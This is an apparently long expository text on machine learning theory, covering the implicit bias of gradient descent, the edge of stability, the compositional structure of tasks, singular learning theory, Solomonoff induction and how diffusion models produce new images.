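Classifiers usually train on a different measure of error, the logistic loss. For each example, a linear model computes a score m, which is positive if the example is on the correct side of the boundary, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). A score of 5 gives a loss of about 0.007 and a score of 10 gives about 0.00005. The loss never reaches zero, so once the model classifies everything correctly, training can always reduce it further by making the weights larger.

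In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied gradient descent on linear models that can classify every training example correctly. They proved that the weights grow forever, but their direction converges to the *maximum-margin* solution, the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to the smallest-norm result, because in both cases gradient descent selects a particular solution from the infinitely many that make no training errors.

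In the paper's illustration, the points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) belong to one class, and (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5) belong to the other. A model that uses only the first input classifies all four correctly, but its boundary is only 0.5 from two of them. A model that weights both inputs equally keeps all four about 1.41 from the boundary, which is the largest margin possible.

Gradient descent finds the second model because points near the boundary affect the weights much more than distant ones. An example's effect on the weights is roughly proportional to e^(−m). If the first model has a weight of 10, the two points in the first class have scores of 5 and 15, so the nearer one has about 22,000 times as much effect. It raises the weight on the second input, which turns the boundary away from the point. Unlike in the two-weight example, the starting weights make no difference in the end.

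The turn is extremely slow. The loss falls roughly as 1/t after t steps, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction falls only as 1/ln(t). Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues think this helps explain why it can pay to keep training after the training error reaches zero. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and recorded the following:

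| Passes through the data | Norm of last layer | Training error | Loss on new photos | Error on new photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The loss on new photos more than doubled while the share of mistakes fell. As the weights grow, the network becomes more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, and the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An engineer who stopped training when this loss began to rise would have stopped too early, although the last 3,600 passes reduced the share of mistakes by only 0.2 percentage points.

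The theorem covers linear models, but it covers deep networks only in special cases, such as when training adjusts a single layer and the ReLUs have stopped switching on and off. *Position* (2026) recounts that Lyu and Li later extended it to a broad family of deep networks and observed margins growing during training on MNIST and CIFAR. In a deep network, however, the result concerns the norm of all the weights together, and many different functions may satisfy it. Soudry and colleagues therefore expect gradient descent to have further biases that determine which of these functions it learns.

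Other optimizers can have different biases. When Soudry and colleagues scaled up one of the inputs in their example by a factor of 20, gradient descent still approached the maximum-margin boundary. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, also made no training errors, but its boundary was still different after two million passes.

### Strong, smooth patterns first

Gradient descent also learns some patterns sooner than others. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and has to learn to multiply by y. If both weights start at the same small value and the steps are very small, the product u = ab grows at the rate

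du/dt = 2u(y − u)

Growth is slow at first, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both are tiny. Then it speeds up, and finally levels off near y. Suppose two such pairs of weights both start from u = 0.001, one learning a strong pattern with y = 4 and the other a weak one with y = 1. The first is half learned at time 1.0, when the second is at less than 1% of its final strength. The second is half learned at time 3.5, so the network seems to learn the patterns in separate stages.

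According to Simon and colleagues, Saxe and colleagues solved the general case in 2014 for networks with many layers but no nonlinear steps. Such networks learn the strongest relations between inputs and outputs first. In photographs, gradual changes in brightness across a large area are usually stronger than fine detail. Several studies have also found that ordinary nonlinear networks learn simpler functions before more complicated ones. Small starting weights, more layers and smaller batches can all strengthen this effect.

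Learning strong patterns first could help generalization because noise, such as a few wrong labels, usually doesn't form a strong pattern. If training stops early, the network will have learned the main patterns and little of the noise. But the order of learning can't be the whole explanation, since many networks train until they fit every example, and by then they have learned the weak patterns and the noise too. In an ordinary linear model that starts from zero, the final weights are the smallest-norm solution, whichever patterns it learned first.

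### The edge of stability

These results assume small steps, but engineers prefer large ones because they make training faster. We can picture the training loss as a landscape in which every setting of the weights is a location and the loss there is its height. The *sharpness* at a location is the curvature in the direction where the landscape curves most. (Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian.)

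In a simple valley with loss ½·S·x², the sharpness is S. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

(1 − ηS)·x

With η = 0.1 and S = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so the weight jumps across the valley but lands closer to the bottom. With S = 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, and the jumps grow without limit. The dividing line is S = 2/η, which is 20 here.

Training can work even when the sharpness is slightly above this limit. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with gradient descent on all the examples at once. The sharpness rose to 2/η and then stayed there or just above. The loss went up and down from one step to the next but kept falling over longer periods. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the sharpness immediately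 began rising again, toward the new limit of 300.

The learning rate can therefore determine which part of the landscape a network ends up in. When one network was trained with very small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200. A learning rate of 0.01 would put the limit at 200. Nobody knows why sharpness rises during training. It rises less in wider networks and on easier tasks, and with the usual loss for classifiers it drops again at the end of training.

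Researchers have an explanation for why the sharpness stops rising. Suppose the curvature in the valley is a weight s, so the loss is ½·s·x². With step size η, each step lowers s by η·x²/2, whichever side of the valley x is on. Large jumps therefore flatten the valley, and once s falls below 2/η, the jumps shrink again. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into an equation for the path that training follows when the jumps are averaged out. The loss falls steadily along this smoothed path. The equation accurately predicted long stretches of training for several kinds of network, including a vision transformer. The derivation is informal and covers only training that uses all the examples at every step. With random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at one value, although larger steps and smaller batches still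 tend to keep it lower.

### Flatness and its problem

Many researchers think flat solutions generalize better. New examples have a slightly different loss landscape from the training examples, so the lowest point moves. If it shifts by 0.1, the loss at the old location rises by ½·200·0.1² = 1 in a valley with sharpness 200, but only by 0.01 in a valley with sharpness 2. A second argument is that we can round the weights in a flat valley without raising the loss much, so the network has a shorter description, and bounds like Wilson's then guarantee a lower error on new inputs.

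But sharpness depends on the weights, and different weights can compute the same function. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then b, with loss (ab − 1)², has a perfect solution wherever ab = 1, and the sharpness there is 2(a² + b²). The sharpness is 4 for the pair (1, 1) and about 200 for the pair (10, 0.1), yet both pairs multiply every input by 1, so they generalize equally well. The weights of ReLU networks can be rescaled in the same way, as the XOR networks showed. Dinh and colleagues made this objection in 2017.

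In this small model, a learning rate of 0.1 would keep gradient descent from settling at the lopsided pair (10, 0.1) and push it toward a more balanced pair that computes the same function. The pressure toward flatness therefore does nothing for generalization here. In a larger network, it could also affect which function the network learns, but that function would not necessarily be better. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues do not claim that sharpness is connected to generalization.

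### Separating the optimizer from the architecture

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared SGD with guess and check, which draws weights at random. They first repeated Chiang and colleagues' experiment. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%.

Peleg and Hein traced this near tie to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which made the weights much larger than usual. Large weights give large scores, so as soon as the network classifies every example correctly, its loss is almost zero and SGD practically stops, even though some examples are still very close to the decision boundary. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check didn't improve, because multiplying all the weights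 in a layer of these networks by the same number doesn't change which digit the network chooses. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random weights that already fit the data, and SGD improved nearly all of them.

Random guessing between two digits would be right about half the time, so most of the gain over chance came without an optimizer. SGD then removed more than three quarters of the remaining errors. This contradicts the strong claim that the optimizer hardly matters, but the architecture still accounts for much of the gain.

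Next, they varied the size of the networks, using three architectures and images of digits, birds and ships:

- *Width.* Making the layers wider improved the networks trained with SGD but made little difference to random networks that fit the data. The chance that a random network fit the data also stayed about the same. SGD found solutions with larger margins in wider networks, so the benefit of width came from the optimizer.
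- *Depth.* Adding layers made random networks worse, and it made SGD's networks worse or left them about the same. Since both methods followed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture.

They don't claim that depth is harmful in general. Guess and check is so slow that they could use at most a few dozen training images, and deeper networks often do better when there is plenty of data. They also left out data augmentation, weight decay and other standard techniques. Even their narrowest network had weights that generalized well, but SGD could find them only with 400 training images, not with a few. They wonder whether engineers need such large networks only because of the optimizers they use.

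The randomness in SGD doesn't seem to be essential for generalization. Peleg and Hein cite Geiping and colleagues, who got comparable results from gradient descent without random batches by adding explicit regularization, an extra term in the loss that steers training toward certain solutions. The maximum-margin theorem doesn't depend on random batches either. Noise may still help in ordinary training.

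### Do networks forget where they started?

If training preserves the preferences of random weights, changes to those starting weights should still show in the finished network. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested this by multiplying the starting weights by different amounts, with the largest 25 times the smallest. They trained convolutional networks with shortcut connections (ResNets) on CIFAR-10 and measured how far apart the best and worst average test accuracies were. These are their results for a nine-layer network with batches of 128 photos:

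| Training procedure | Gap in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001, 300 passes | 26.5 |
| The same for 5,000 passes | about 26 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong weight decay | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Standard recipe for SGD | 0.0 |

In the first row, accuracy was 85.0% with the smallest starting weights and 58.6% with the largest, although all these networks got more than 99.5% of the training photos right. The standard recipe, which combines a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, weight decay and augmentation, eliminated this gap and gave the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

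The network with two weights shows how the final weights can depend on the starting weights. With infinitely small steps, a² and b² change at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant. Starting from (3, 0), training would end near (3.02, 0.33), whereas starting from (0.1, 0.1) it would end at (1, 1). Weight decay shrinks the difference between a² and b² a little at every step. Larger steps, random batches and Adam, which scales the two gradients differently, also gradually reduce it.

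Das and colleagues use this to estimate how long forgetting takes. For K steps with learning rate η, batch size b and weight decay λ, they measure the progress as

- Kη²/b for the noise in SGD
- Kηλ for weight decay
- Kη for Adam

Much of the forgetting has happened once the relevant number reaches a few units. With SGD at the low learning rate, the first formula gives only 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, which explains why training longer didn't help. At a learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay that brought the second number to 0.94 left a gap of 17.4 points. Making the weight decay five times as strong brought the number to 4.7 and reduced the gap to less than a point. The researchers call these formulas an organizing principle because they have proved them only for much simpler networks.

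They conclude that the simplicity that matters in practice comes from training, not from random weights' preference for simple functions. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. They changed only the size of the starting weights, so a gap of zero can't show that the architecture's preferences disappeared. Their networks also use batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, so multiplying the starting weights has little effect on how the untrained network classifies photos. But it has a large effect on training, because a step of a given size changes large weights proportionally less. The 26.5-point gap may mostly reflect how far the weights moved, rather than which functions were likely at the start. Either way, the choice of training procedure made a large difference among networks that all fit their training data.

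### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues think results like these are the beginnings of a scientific theory, which they call *learning mechanics*. The theory would use the architecture, data, training objective and update rule to predict a network's loss, sharpness or typical features. It would do this without following every weight, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule.

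Some researchers argue that the main obstacle to understanding deep networks is complexity, not opacity. The rules of training are known exactly, and a researcher can record every weight, gradient and hidden value at any moment, which makes the networks unusually good subjects for experiments. But millions or billions of weights affect one another in nonlinear ways, and nobody has a simple description of the data either. The networks therefore still aren't inspectable, and they remain black boxes in Rudin's sense.

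The theory already predicts the level where sharpness stops rising and the smoothed course of training when there are no random batches. If an engineer doubles both the batch size and the learning rate of SGD and takes half as many steps, training usually follows nearly the same path. Another result gives rules for adjusting the starting weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. With these rules, the best learning rate stays nearly constant, so engineers can find it on a small model and use it for a large one.

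Researchers can also predict how well some networks will generalize, mainly those whose weights barely change during training. If a network's output is scaled up enough, tiny changes in the weights can fit the data, and the network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. Simon and colleagues call this the *lazy* regime. Its mathematics is manageable, but the network doesn't learn new features, so the predictions often overestimate how much data real networks need. Scaling the output down produces the *rich* regime, where features do change, but researchers still lack a general theory of it.

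Many theorists assume that real networks, which have limited width and are trained in finite steps, approximate ideal networks of infinite size trained with infinitely small steps. Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute this assumption. The results on noise don't refute it, because although random batches can help a network generalize and depend less on its starting weights, explicit regularization can do both too.

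The theory can't yet explain the exponents in scaling laws, or why Adam beats SGD at training large language models. It also has no general answer to whether deep networks minimize some precise kind of complexity. The known candidates, such as the norm of the weights, are exact only in special cases. Nor does the theory explain how the pressure toward flatter regions affects what features a network learns, or why that pressure sometimes improves generalization. Simon and colleagues expect progress on these questions within a decade, but they think it will also require a theory of the data.

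## The case that deep networks fit the layered structure of real tasks

A preference for simple functions helps a network only if the functions behind real tasks are simple in the same way. Some researchers think most real tasks are simple in that they consist of small steps, each of which needs only a few earlier results. A network with many layers suits such tasks because each layer can build on what the previous one produced.

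### Folding a line ten times

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections inside InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They found a neuron that responds to dog heads and gets its input from neurons for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A neuron for cars gets its input from neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies. The same edge detectors contribute to wheels, faces and buildings, so the network doesn't need a separate set for each category.

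A small calculation shows how much a network can save by building on earlier results. The function

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. It takes two ReLU units. If a second layer applies g to the output of the first, the graph has two peaks, and a third layer makes four. Ten layers make 512 peaks with only 20 units. A network with a single hidden layer has to make every bend in the graph separately, and each unit adds at most one. The graph has 1,023 bends, so this network needs at least 1,023 units.

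Mathematicians have found many functions like this, but they usually construct them to show an advantage of depth. Layered structure doesn't always require a deep network. The staircase light with twenty switches is a chain of 19 XORs, yet a network with one hidden layer of twenty units can compute it.

### Eight inputs, two at a time

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse*, studied a broader class of functions. Suppose a function has eight inputs but combines them only in pairs:

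f = h₇( h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)) )

This is a binary tree of seven functions with two inputs each. To approximate a function of d inputs to within an error of ε, a network needs a number of parameters on the order of

- ε^(−d/m) if the function can combine its inputs in any way
- (d − 1)·ε^(−2/m) if the function is a binary tree and the network is deep

Here m measures how smooth the function is (roughly, how many times we can differentiate it). With d = 8, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives 100 million and the second gives 700.

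We can get the same numbers from lookup tables. Divide the range of each input into ten parts and store one value for every combination. Eight inputs have 10⁸ combinations. Each function in the tree has only two inputs, so its table has 100 entries, and seven tables have 700. With sixteen inputs, the single table would need 10¹⁶ entries and the tree only 1,500. This explosive growth with the number of inputs is the *curse of dimensionality*. (The formulas leave out constant factors, and errors near the bottom of the tree can grow on the way up.)

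Shallow networks gain nothing from the tree because they are "blind" to this structure, as Poggio and colleagues put it. A deep network doesn't have to match the tree exactly, because any connections that the tree lacks can have zero weight.

These formulas count parameters. They show that a fairly small deep network with the right weights exists, but gradient descent may not find those weights, and finding them might take more examples than anyone has.

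### A made-up language for cats and dogs

To find out how many examples training needs, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, invented a family of layered tasks called the *random hierarchy model*. A tiny version has two classes, three hidden features (A, B and C) and three visible symbols (p, q and r):

| Item | Two ways to write it |
|---|---|
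| cat | AB or CA |
| dog | BB or AC |
| A | pq or rr |
| B | qp or pr |
| C | rq or qq |

To make a cat, we might choose AB, then write A as pq and B as pr, which gives "pqpr". Cats and dogs can each be written in eight ways. The network sees only the four symbols and the class, and has to learn to classify new strings. In the real experiments, a computer chose the rules at random.

In general, there are n_c classes and L levels of rules, each item has m alternative spellings, and each spelling has s parts. An input then has d = s^L symbols, and the number of possible inputs is

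n_c · m^((d−1)/(s−1))

Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer needed a fixed share of all these inputs. Networks with more than L layers needed only about

n_c · m^L

The next table shows the difference for eight classes, eight visible symbols, eight spellings per item and two parts per spelling.

| Levels | Symbols per input | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
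|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | about 500 |
| 3 | 8 | 17 million | about 4,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 280 trillion | about 33,000 |

The result for shallow networks comes from inputs with only four symbols, so the enormous gaps in the lower rows are an extrapolation. The researchers also held shallow networks to an easier standard. They counted the examples a shallow network needed to reduce its error to 70% of the error from guessing, but they required deep networks to reach 10%.

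Deep networks succeed by learning which spellings mean the same thing. In the tiny version, every string that starts with "rq" or "qq" is a cat, and every string that starts with "qp" or "pr" is a dog. Strings that start with "pq" or "rr" are cats half the time. Someone who counts how often each pair appears with each class can therefore sort the six pairs into three groups without knowing the rules. Replacing each pair with the name of its group turns four symbols into two, and the same method works on the next level.

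To check that networks do something similar, the researchers swapped pairs in the input for others with the same meaning and measured how much the numbers inside each layer changed. With few training examples, these numbers changed a lot. With around n_c·m^L examples, swaps at the lowest level stopped affecting the second layer and those after it, and the network's errors on new inputs fell at the same time.

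A rough calculation shows why it takes this many examples. In the second-to-last table row above, with three levels, there are 64 possible pairs and 8 classes, or 512 combinations at each position. With 1,000 examples, each combination appears about twice, so chance alone changes the counts by about 70%. That hides the real differences between pairs, which are only about 35%. With 4,096 examples, each combination appears about eight times, and the noise falls to about the size of the real differences. With more examples than that, the real differences begin to stand out.

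(Gradient descent may not be the most efficient way to use these counts. When there are many classes, a method that sorts pairs into groups directly can find the ones with the same meaning using fewer examples.)

Depth alone isn't enough. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained deep networks in the lazy regime, where they don't learn new features, and these networks suffered from the curse of dimensionality even when their layout matched the task. Deep networks also failed when the researchers chose rules that make every pair equally common in every class. Even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, the networks did little better than guessing, particularly with more than two symbols. The staircase light is the simplest task of this kind, because we can predict the light no better than by guessing unless we know the position of every switch. The task has a layered structure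 and a short description, but gradient descent can't learn it efficiently when there are many switches.

Real tasks may lack this difficulty. An eye in a photograph makes a face more likely, even before we know what else is in the picture. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that if photographs in CIFAR-10 have three levels and between 5 and 15 spellings per item, a network needs between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has counted the levels or spellings in a photograph, and assuming four levels would raise the estimate to between about 6,000 and 500,000. The model also leaves out the ambiguity, mistakes and rare words that are common in real language.

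The random hierarchy model weakens some competing explanations of how deep networks avoid the curse of dimensionality. A learner might avoid it if the right answer changes smoothly with the input, or depends on only a few combinations of the input values. Deep networks learn the random hierarchy model even though changing one symbol can change the class and the class depends on every symbol.

### Learning as a search for programs

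Computer programs also consist of small steps. We can turn any efficient computation into a reasonably small circuit of two-bit logic gates, and ReLU units can reproduce those gates. So if an efficient program can do a task, a network of manageable size can do it too. Poggio argued in 2023 that all efficiently computable functions have the kind of structure that helps deep networks, and *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) discusses the same connection.

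Some researchers at AI companies and in mechanistic interpretability go further and suspect that training is a form of *program synthesis*, a search for a short program that explains the data. On this view, the network does well on new inputs because gradient descent finds a procedure that could have produced the examples, rather than just fitting a curve through them.

Their most direct evidence comes from networks that people have managed to read, such as the one that adds by rotation and the one with the dog-head neuron. They also think the hypothesis explains the experiment with random labels, since only the correct labels have a short explanation. But Wilson's polynomials behave the same way, and nobody thinks fitting a polynomial is a search through programs.

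Supporters also point out that separately trained networks often end up alike inside. A simple linear formula can often convert the internal numbers of a transformer into those of a convolutional network trained on the same photos. Edge detectors in image networks resemble cells in the visual cortex of primates. If only a few good programs exist for a task, different searches should find similar ones. But the similarity might also come from the data, or from a bias that gradient descent has in every network. Supporters accept that they can't yet rule out such a bias.

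They admit that clean examples are rare and that most of what happens inside large networks looks messy. In reply, they cite a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording used neuroscience methods to study a chip that ran old Atari games. Disabling transistors one at a time revealed little about how the games worked, even though the chip was certainly running programs. The comparison shows that a messy network could contain a program, but it isn't evidence that one does, because people could give the same reply however many networks they failed to read.

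A deeper problem is defining what it means for weights to contain a program. Changing one instruction can completely change what a program does, but a small change to a network's weights usually changes its output only slightly. If we gradually changed weights that carry out one program into weights that carry out another, there would be no obvious point at which the first program became the second. No one knows how gradient descent could search for programs so efficiently, either. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible programs 100 bits long, far too many to try one by one.

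Critics also object that a file of weights is already a program, and every network with the same architecture has a file of the same length, so it isn't clear what a "short" program means. Supporters answer that they mean the *effective* program, which leaves out units that never switch on and other parts that don't affect the output. Critics also argue that a preference for short programs should apply to any subject, so architecture should make little difference. The experiments with plain networks on CIFAR-10 showed that both architecture and augmentation can make a large difference.

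Cryptography limits which short programs training can find. Cryptographers use *pseudorandom functions*, which have short programs but produce outputs that, as far as anyone knows, no efficient method can tell apart from coin tosses. If ordinary training could learn these functions from examples, it would break widely used codes. The hypothesis therefore needs to explain which short programs training can find, as its supporters accept.

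### How much room a solution has

The proposed way to measure an effective program comes from *singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory concerns an idealized learner that chooses weights at random, but gives less probability to weights that fit the examples badly. We can divide the possible weights into regions, each around a different solution, and give each region a score called its *free energy*:

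F ≈ n·L + λ·ln(n)

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss of the region's best weights, and λ is the *learning coefficient*. The learner is most likely to choose weights from the region with the lowest F. Each increase of 1 in F makes a region about 2.7 times less likely.

λ measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as we require a better fit. If the loss must be within ε of the best value in the region, the volume of weights that qualify shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Suppose the loss is w² for a single weight w. To keep the loss below 0.01, w must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, a range of 0.2. Keeping it below 0.0001 narrows the range to 0.02. Making ε a hundred times smaller made the range ten times smaller, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the range shrinks only from 0.63 to 0.2, and λ is ¼. If w has no effect on the loss, the range doesn't shrink at all, and λ is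 0.

In the simplest models, λ is half the number of weights. In networks it can be much lower. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always zero. When a is zero, b can have any value, so λ is only ½ even though the network has two weights. Weights that lead out of an inactive unit can also have any value.

The formula describes a trade-off between fit and λ. Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.02 and λ = 10, and a more detailed one has a loss of 0.01 and λ = 50:

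| Examples | F for the crude solution | F for the detailed solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 + 69 = 89 | 10 + 345 = 355 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 + 115 = 2,115 | 1,000 + 576 = 1,576 |

With 1,000 examples the learner almost certainly ends up with the crude solution, and with 100,000 it ends up with the detailed one. If two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower λ is more likely, and with 1,000 examples a difference of 2 in λ makes it about a million times as likely. Simple functions have the same kind of advantage among random networks that fit the data.

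Singular learning theory therefore gives a precise meaning to the idea that only some weights count, without requiring us to say exactly where one program ends and another begins. But a low λ isn't the same as a short program, and nobody has proved that the two generally go together. λ also depends on the architecture, so a function can have a low λ in one kind of network and a high one in another.

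The classical theory also doesn't cover gradient descent. In a big enough network, some settings of the weights compute a pseudorandom function, and the idealized learner would eventually choose them because they fit the data. Gradient descent would practically never find them, but it does have trouble leaving regions where many weights have no effect, because the gradient for those weights is zero. Supporters of the theory think this gives gradient descent a similar bias toward low λ, though they don't have a general proof.

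### A bet on every program

The researchers who compare training to program synthesis have in mind an ideal learner that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. *Solomonoff induction* gives each program that could have produced the data so far a weight of 2^(−k), where k is the program's length in bits. To predict the next symbol, it adds up the weights of the programs that predict each possible symbol.

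Suppose we have seen 01010101 and only two programs fit. One is 12 bits long and keeps alternating, and the other is 20 bits long and switches to printing only 1s. The shorter program has 2⁸ = 256 times the weight of the longer one, so we predict that the next symbol will be 0 with probability 256/257, or about 99.6%.

We can measure this learner's loss in bits, so that giving a probability of ½ to what happens means a loss of one bit and giving it ¼ means a loss of two. Over the whole sequence, the learner's total loss is at most k bits more than that of any predictor with a k-bit program, wherever the data came from. This is because the learner's probability for the data is a sum over all programs, so it is at least 2^(−k) times the probability that the k-bit predictor gives. Over a million symbols, for example, Solomonoff induction does worse than a 1,000-bit predictor by at most 0.001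 bits per symbol on average.

No computer can run this learner, because some programs run forever without printing another symbol and no general method can identify them all in advance. Legg's short predictor avoids this problem by giving each program a time limit.

The definition also depends on the programming language. On the 19-value problem, most people think f(x) = x is simpler than x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), but we could invent a language in which the second function takes a single letter and f(x) = x takes a whole line. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that we can describe *any* preference as a preference for short descriptions, by giving short codes to whatever we already think likely. A program that translates one language into another adds only a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters over a billion symbols but can matter more than everything else when there are only three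 examples.

### Short for whom?

Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring how accessible a program is to a particular learner, rather than looking for a language that is simple in an absolute sense. Their example is the text of *Hamlet*, which is very long when written out in full and shorter as a compressed file. Someone with an internet connection can get it with one line of code, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title. A learner's *information vantage point* is all the information it can already draw on. They propose using Solomonoff induction with programs that can look up any of this information.

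More information helps a learner only if it can find what it needs. Borges imagined a library that contains every possible 410-page book, including one with all the answers to next year's exams. Directions to that book would be about as long as the book, so the library is useless.

The main theorem limits how far any other predictor can beat this learner. Let q be the information available, x the data and p the other predictor's code. Then

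(learner's loss) − (other predictor's loss) ≤ I(p : x) + constant

where I(p : x) is the number of bits by which the shortest description of x, given q, gets shorter if we also have p. (The paper uses a closely related quantity that counts all programs.) Suppose the data takes 5,000 bits to describe with q alone and 4,200 bits with q and p. The other predictor can then win by at most 800 bits plus the constant. It can win only because its code already contained information about the data that the learner didn't have.

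This improves on the older guarantee, which depends on the length of the other program. A long program may consist mostly of random numbers that have nothing to do with the data, and these no longer count. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program can't, on average, write a predictor that contains much more information about the data than it does. An engineer can therefore give a learner everything she knows, but she can't add useful information that she doesn't have.

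They argue that this is the only known answer to the No Free Lunch problem that doesn't rely on past success. They claim we can guarantee only that no predictor we could realistically have built would have done much better than the learner, not that the learner will predict well.

The theorem is harder to connect to real networks. The vantage point solves the language problem for an AI agent with a hard drive and an internet connection, because the agent can already get any programming language it might need from them. An untrained network has no such store of languages. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that its vantage point might consist of common computing operations, but this is too vague for us to predict whether a particular network will treat the missing staircase case as a staircase or a doorbell.

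They call their evidence about networks preliminary. Random networks that fit the data tend to compute functions that narrow networks can also compute, and narrow networks are related to small circuits. Jacot showed that, under certain assumptions, one measure of the size of a network's weights is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit for the same function. It isn't clear that ordinary training makes this measure small. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network on the output of random programs, and it learned to predict new sequences somewhat as Solomonoff induction would. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the training data can't fully explain this, so the network must have had a suitable bias before training. It isn't known whether that bias extends to short programs in general.

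The theorem also assumes the learner has unlimited computing time. With enough examples, such a learner would recognize the output of a pseudorandom function and predict the rest, which no practical network can do. A theory of real networks has to explain which short programs a learner can find with limited computation. Ebtekar and colleagues leave the trade-off between computing time and examples to other work.

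## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

Data, architecture, training procedure and a match with the task could all help a network generalize at the same time, and most of the evidence so far fits more than one of them. The random-label experiment, for example, shows that labels matter, but nobody disputes that. A more useful experiment changes one ingredient and keeps the others the same, in a case where the explanations predict different results. In their extreme forms, they predict the following:

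| Explanation | What should change how well a network generalizes | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Data and scale | The number and variety of examples | The architecture, given enough data |
| Architecture | The network's layout, even with the same data | The optimizer |
| Training procedure | Step size, batch size and when training stops, even in the same network | Which functions random weights favor |
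| Match with the task | Rearranging the data without removing any information | Extra data, if its structure doesn't suit the network |

Few researchers hold these extreme versions, so the experiments mostly show how far each prediction holds.

### Why an image generator doesn't just copy

Image generators make a good test because we can check whether they have copied a training image. Most are *diffusion models*. Engineers add random noise to photos and train a network to recover the originals. To make a new image, they start with pure noise and apply the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

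A network that did this job perfectly would only reproduce its training photos. Suppose there are two one-pixel training images, black (−1) and white (+1), and the noisy pixel is 0.5. The best guess for the original is an average of −1 and +1, weighted by how likely each image was to produce 0.5. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the white image is e^(1/σ²) times as likely as the black one to have produced it.

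| Noise (σ) | White is more likely by a factor of | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 70 billion | 1.00 |

Each guess moves the pixel closer to white, which makes white more likely at the next step, until the pixel is exactly white. With real photos, the same feedback leads to one training photo.

Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a classifier can fit every training label and still do well on new photos, but a diffusion model that reaches the lowest possible training error produces copies of its training images. Real diffusion models do make new images, so something must keep them from reaching that minimum while still letting them produce sensible pictures.

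### A mosaic of patches

Kamb and Ganguli (*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, 2024) attribute convolutional diffusion models' ability to generate new images to convolution itself. A convolution covers only a limited neighborhood (*locality*) and uses the same weights everywhere (*weight sharing*), so the network can't compare the whole image with whole training photos. Instead, each small patch moves toward a similar patch from some training photo, and distant patches can match different photos.

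The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. If the network uses patches of three by three pixels, every pixel in a finished image must be black or white and match the majority color of the patch around it. A single black pixel on a white background fails, because eight of the nine pixels in its patch are white. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide pass. An image 32 pixels wide has room for 16 two-pixel stripes, each either black or white, so two training images give at least 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible results.

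Kamb and Ganguli worked out a formula for the best possible denoiser with these two restrictions. The formula needs no training. They gave it and a trained network the same starting noise, then compared the finished images pixel by pixel. For networks without attention, on four sets of small images, the formula typically explained between 89% and 96% of the variation in the network's output. It also predicted some of the mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, the networks use patches less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image becomes a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere.

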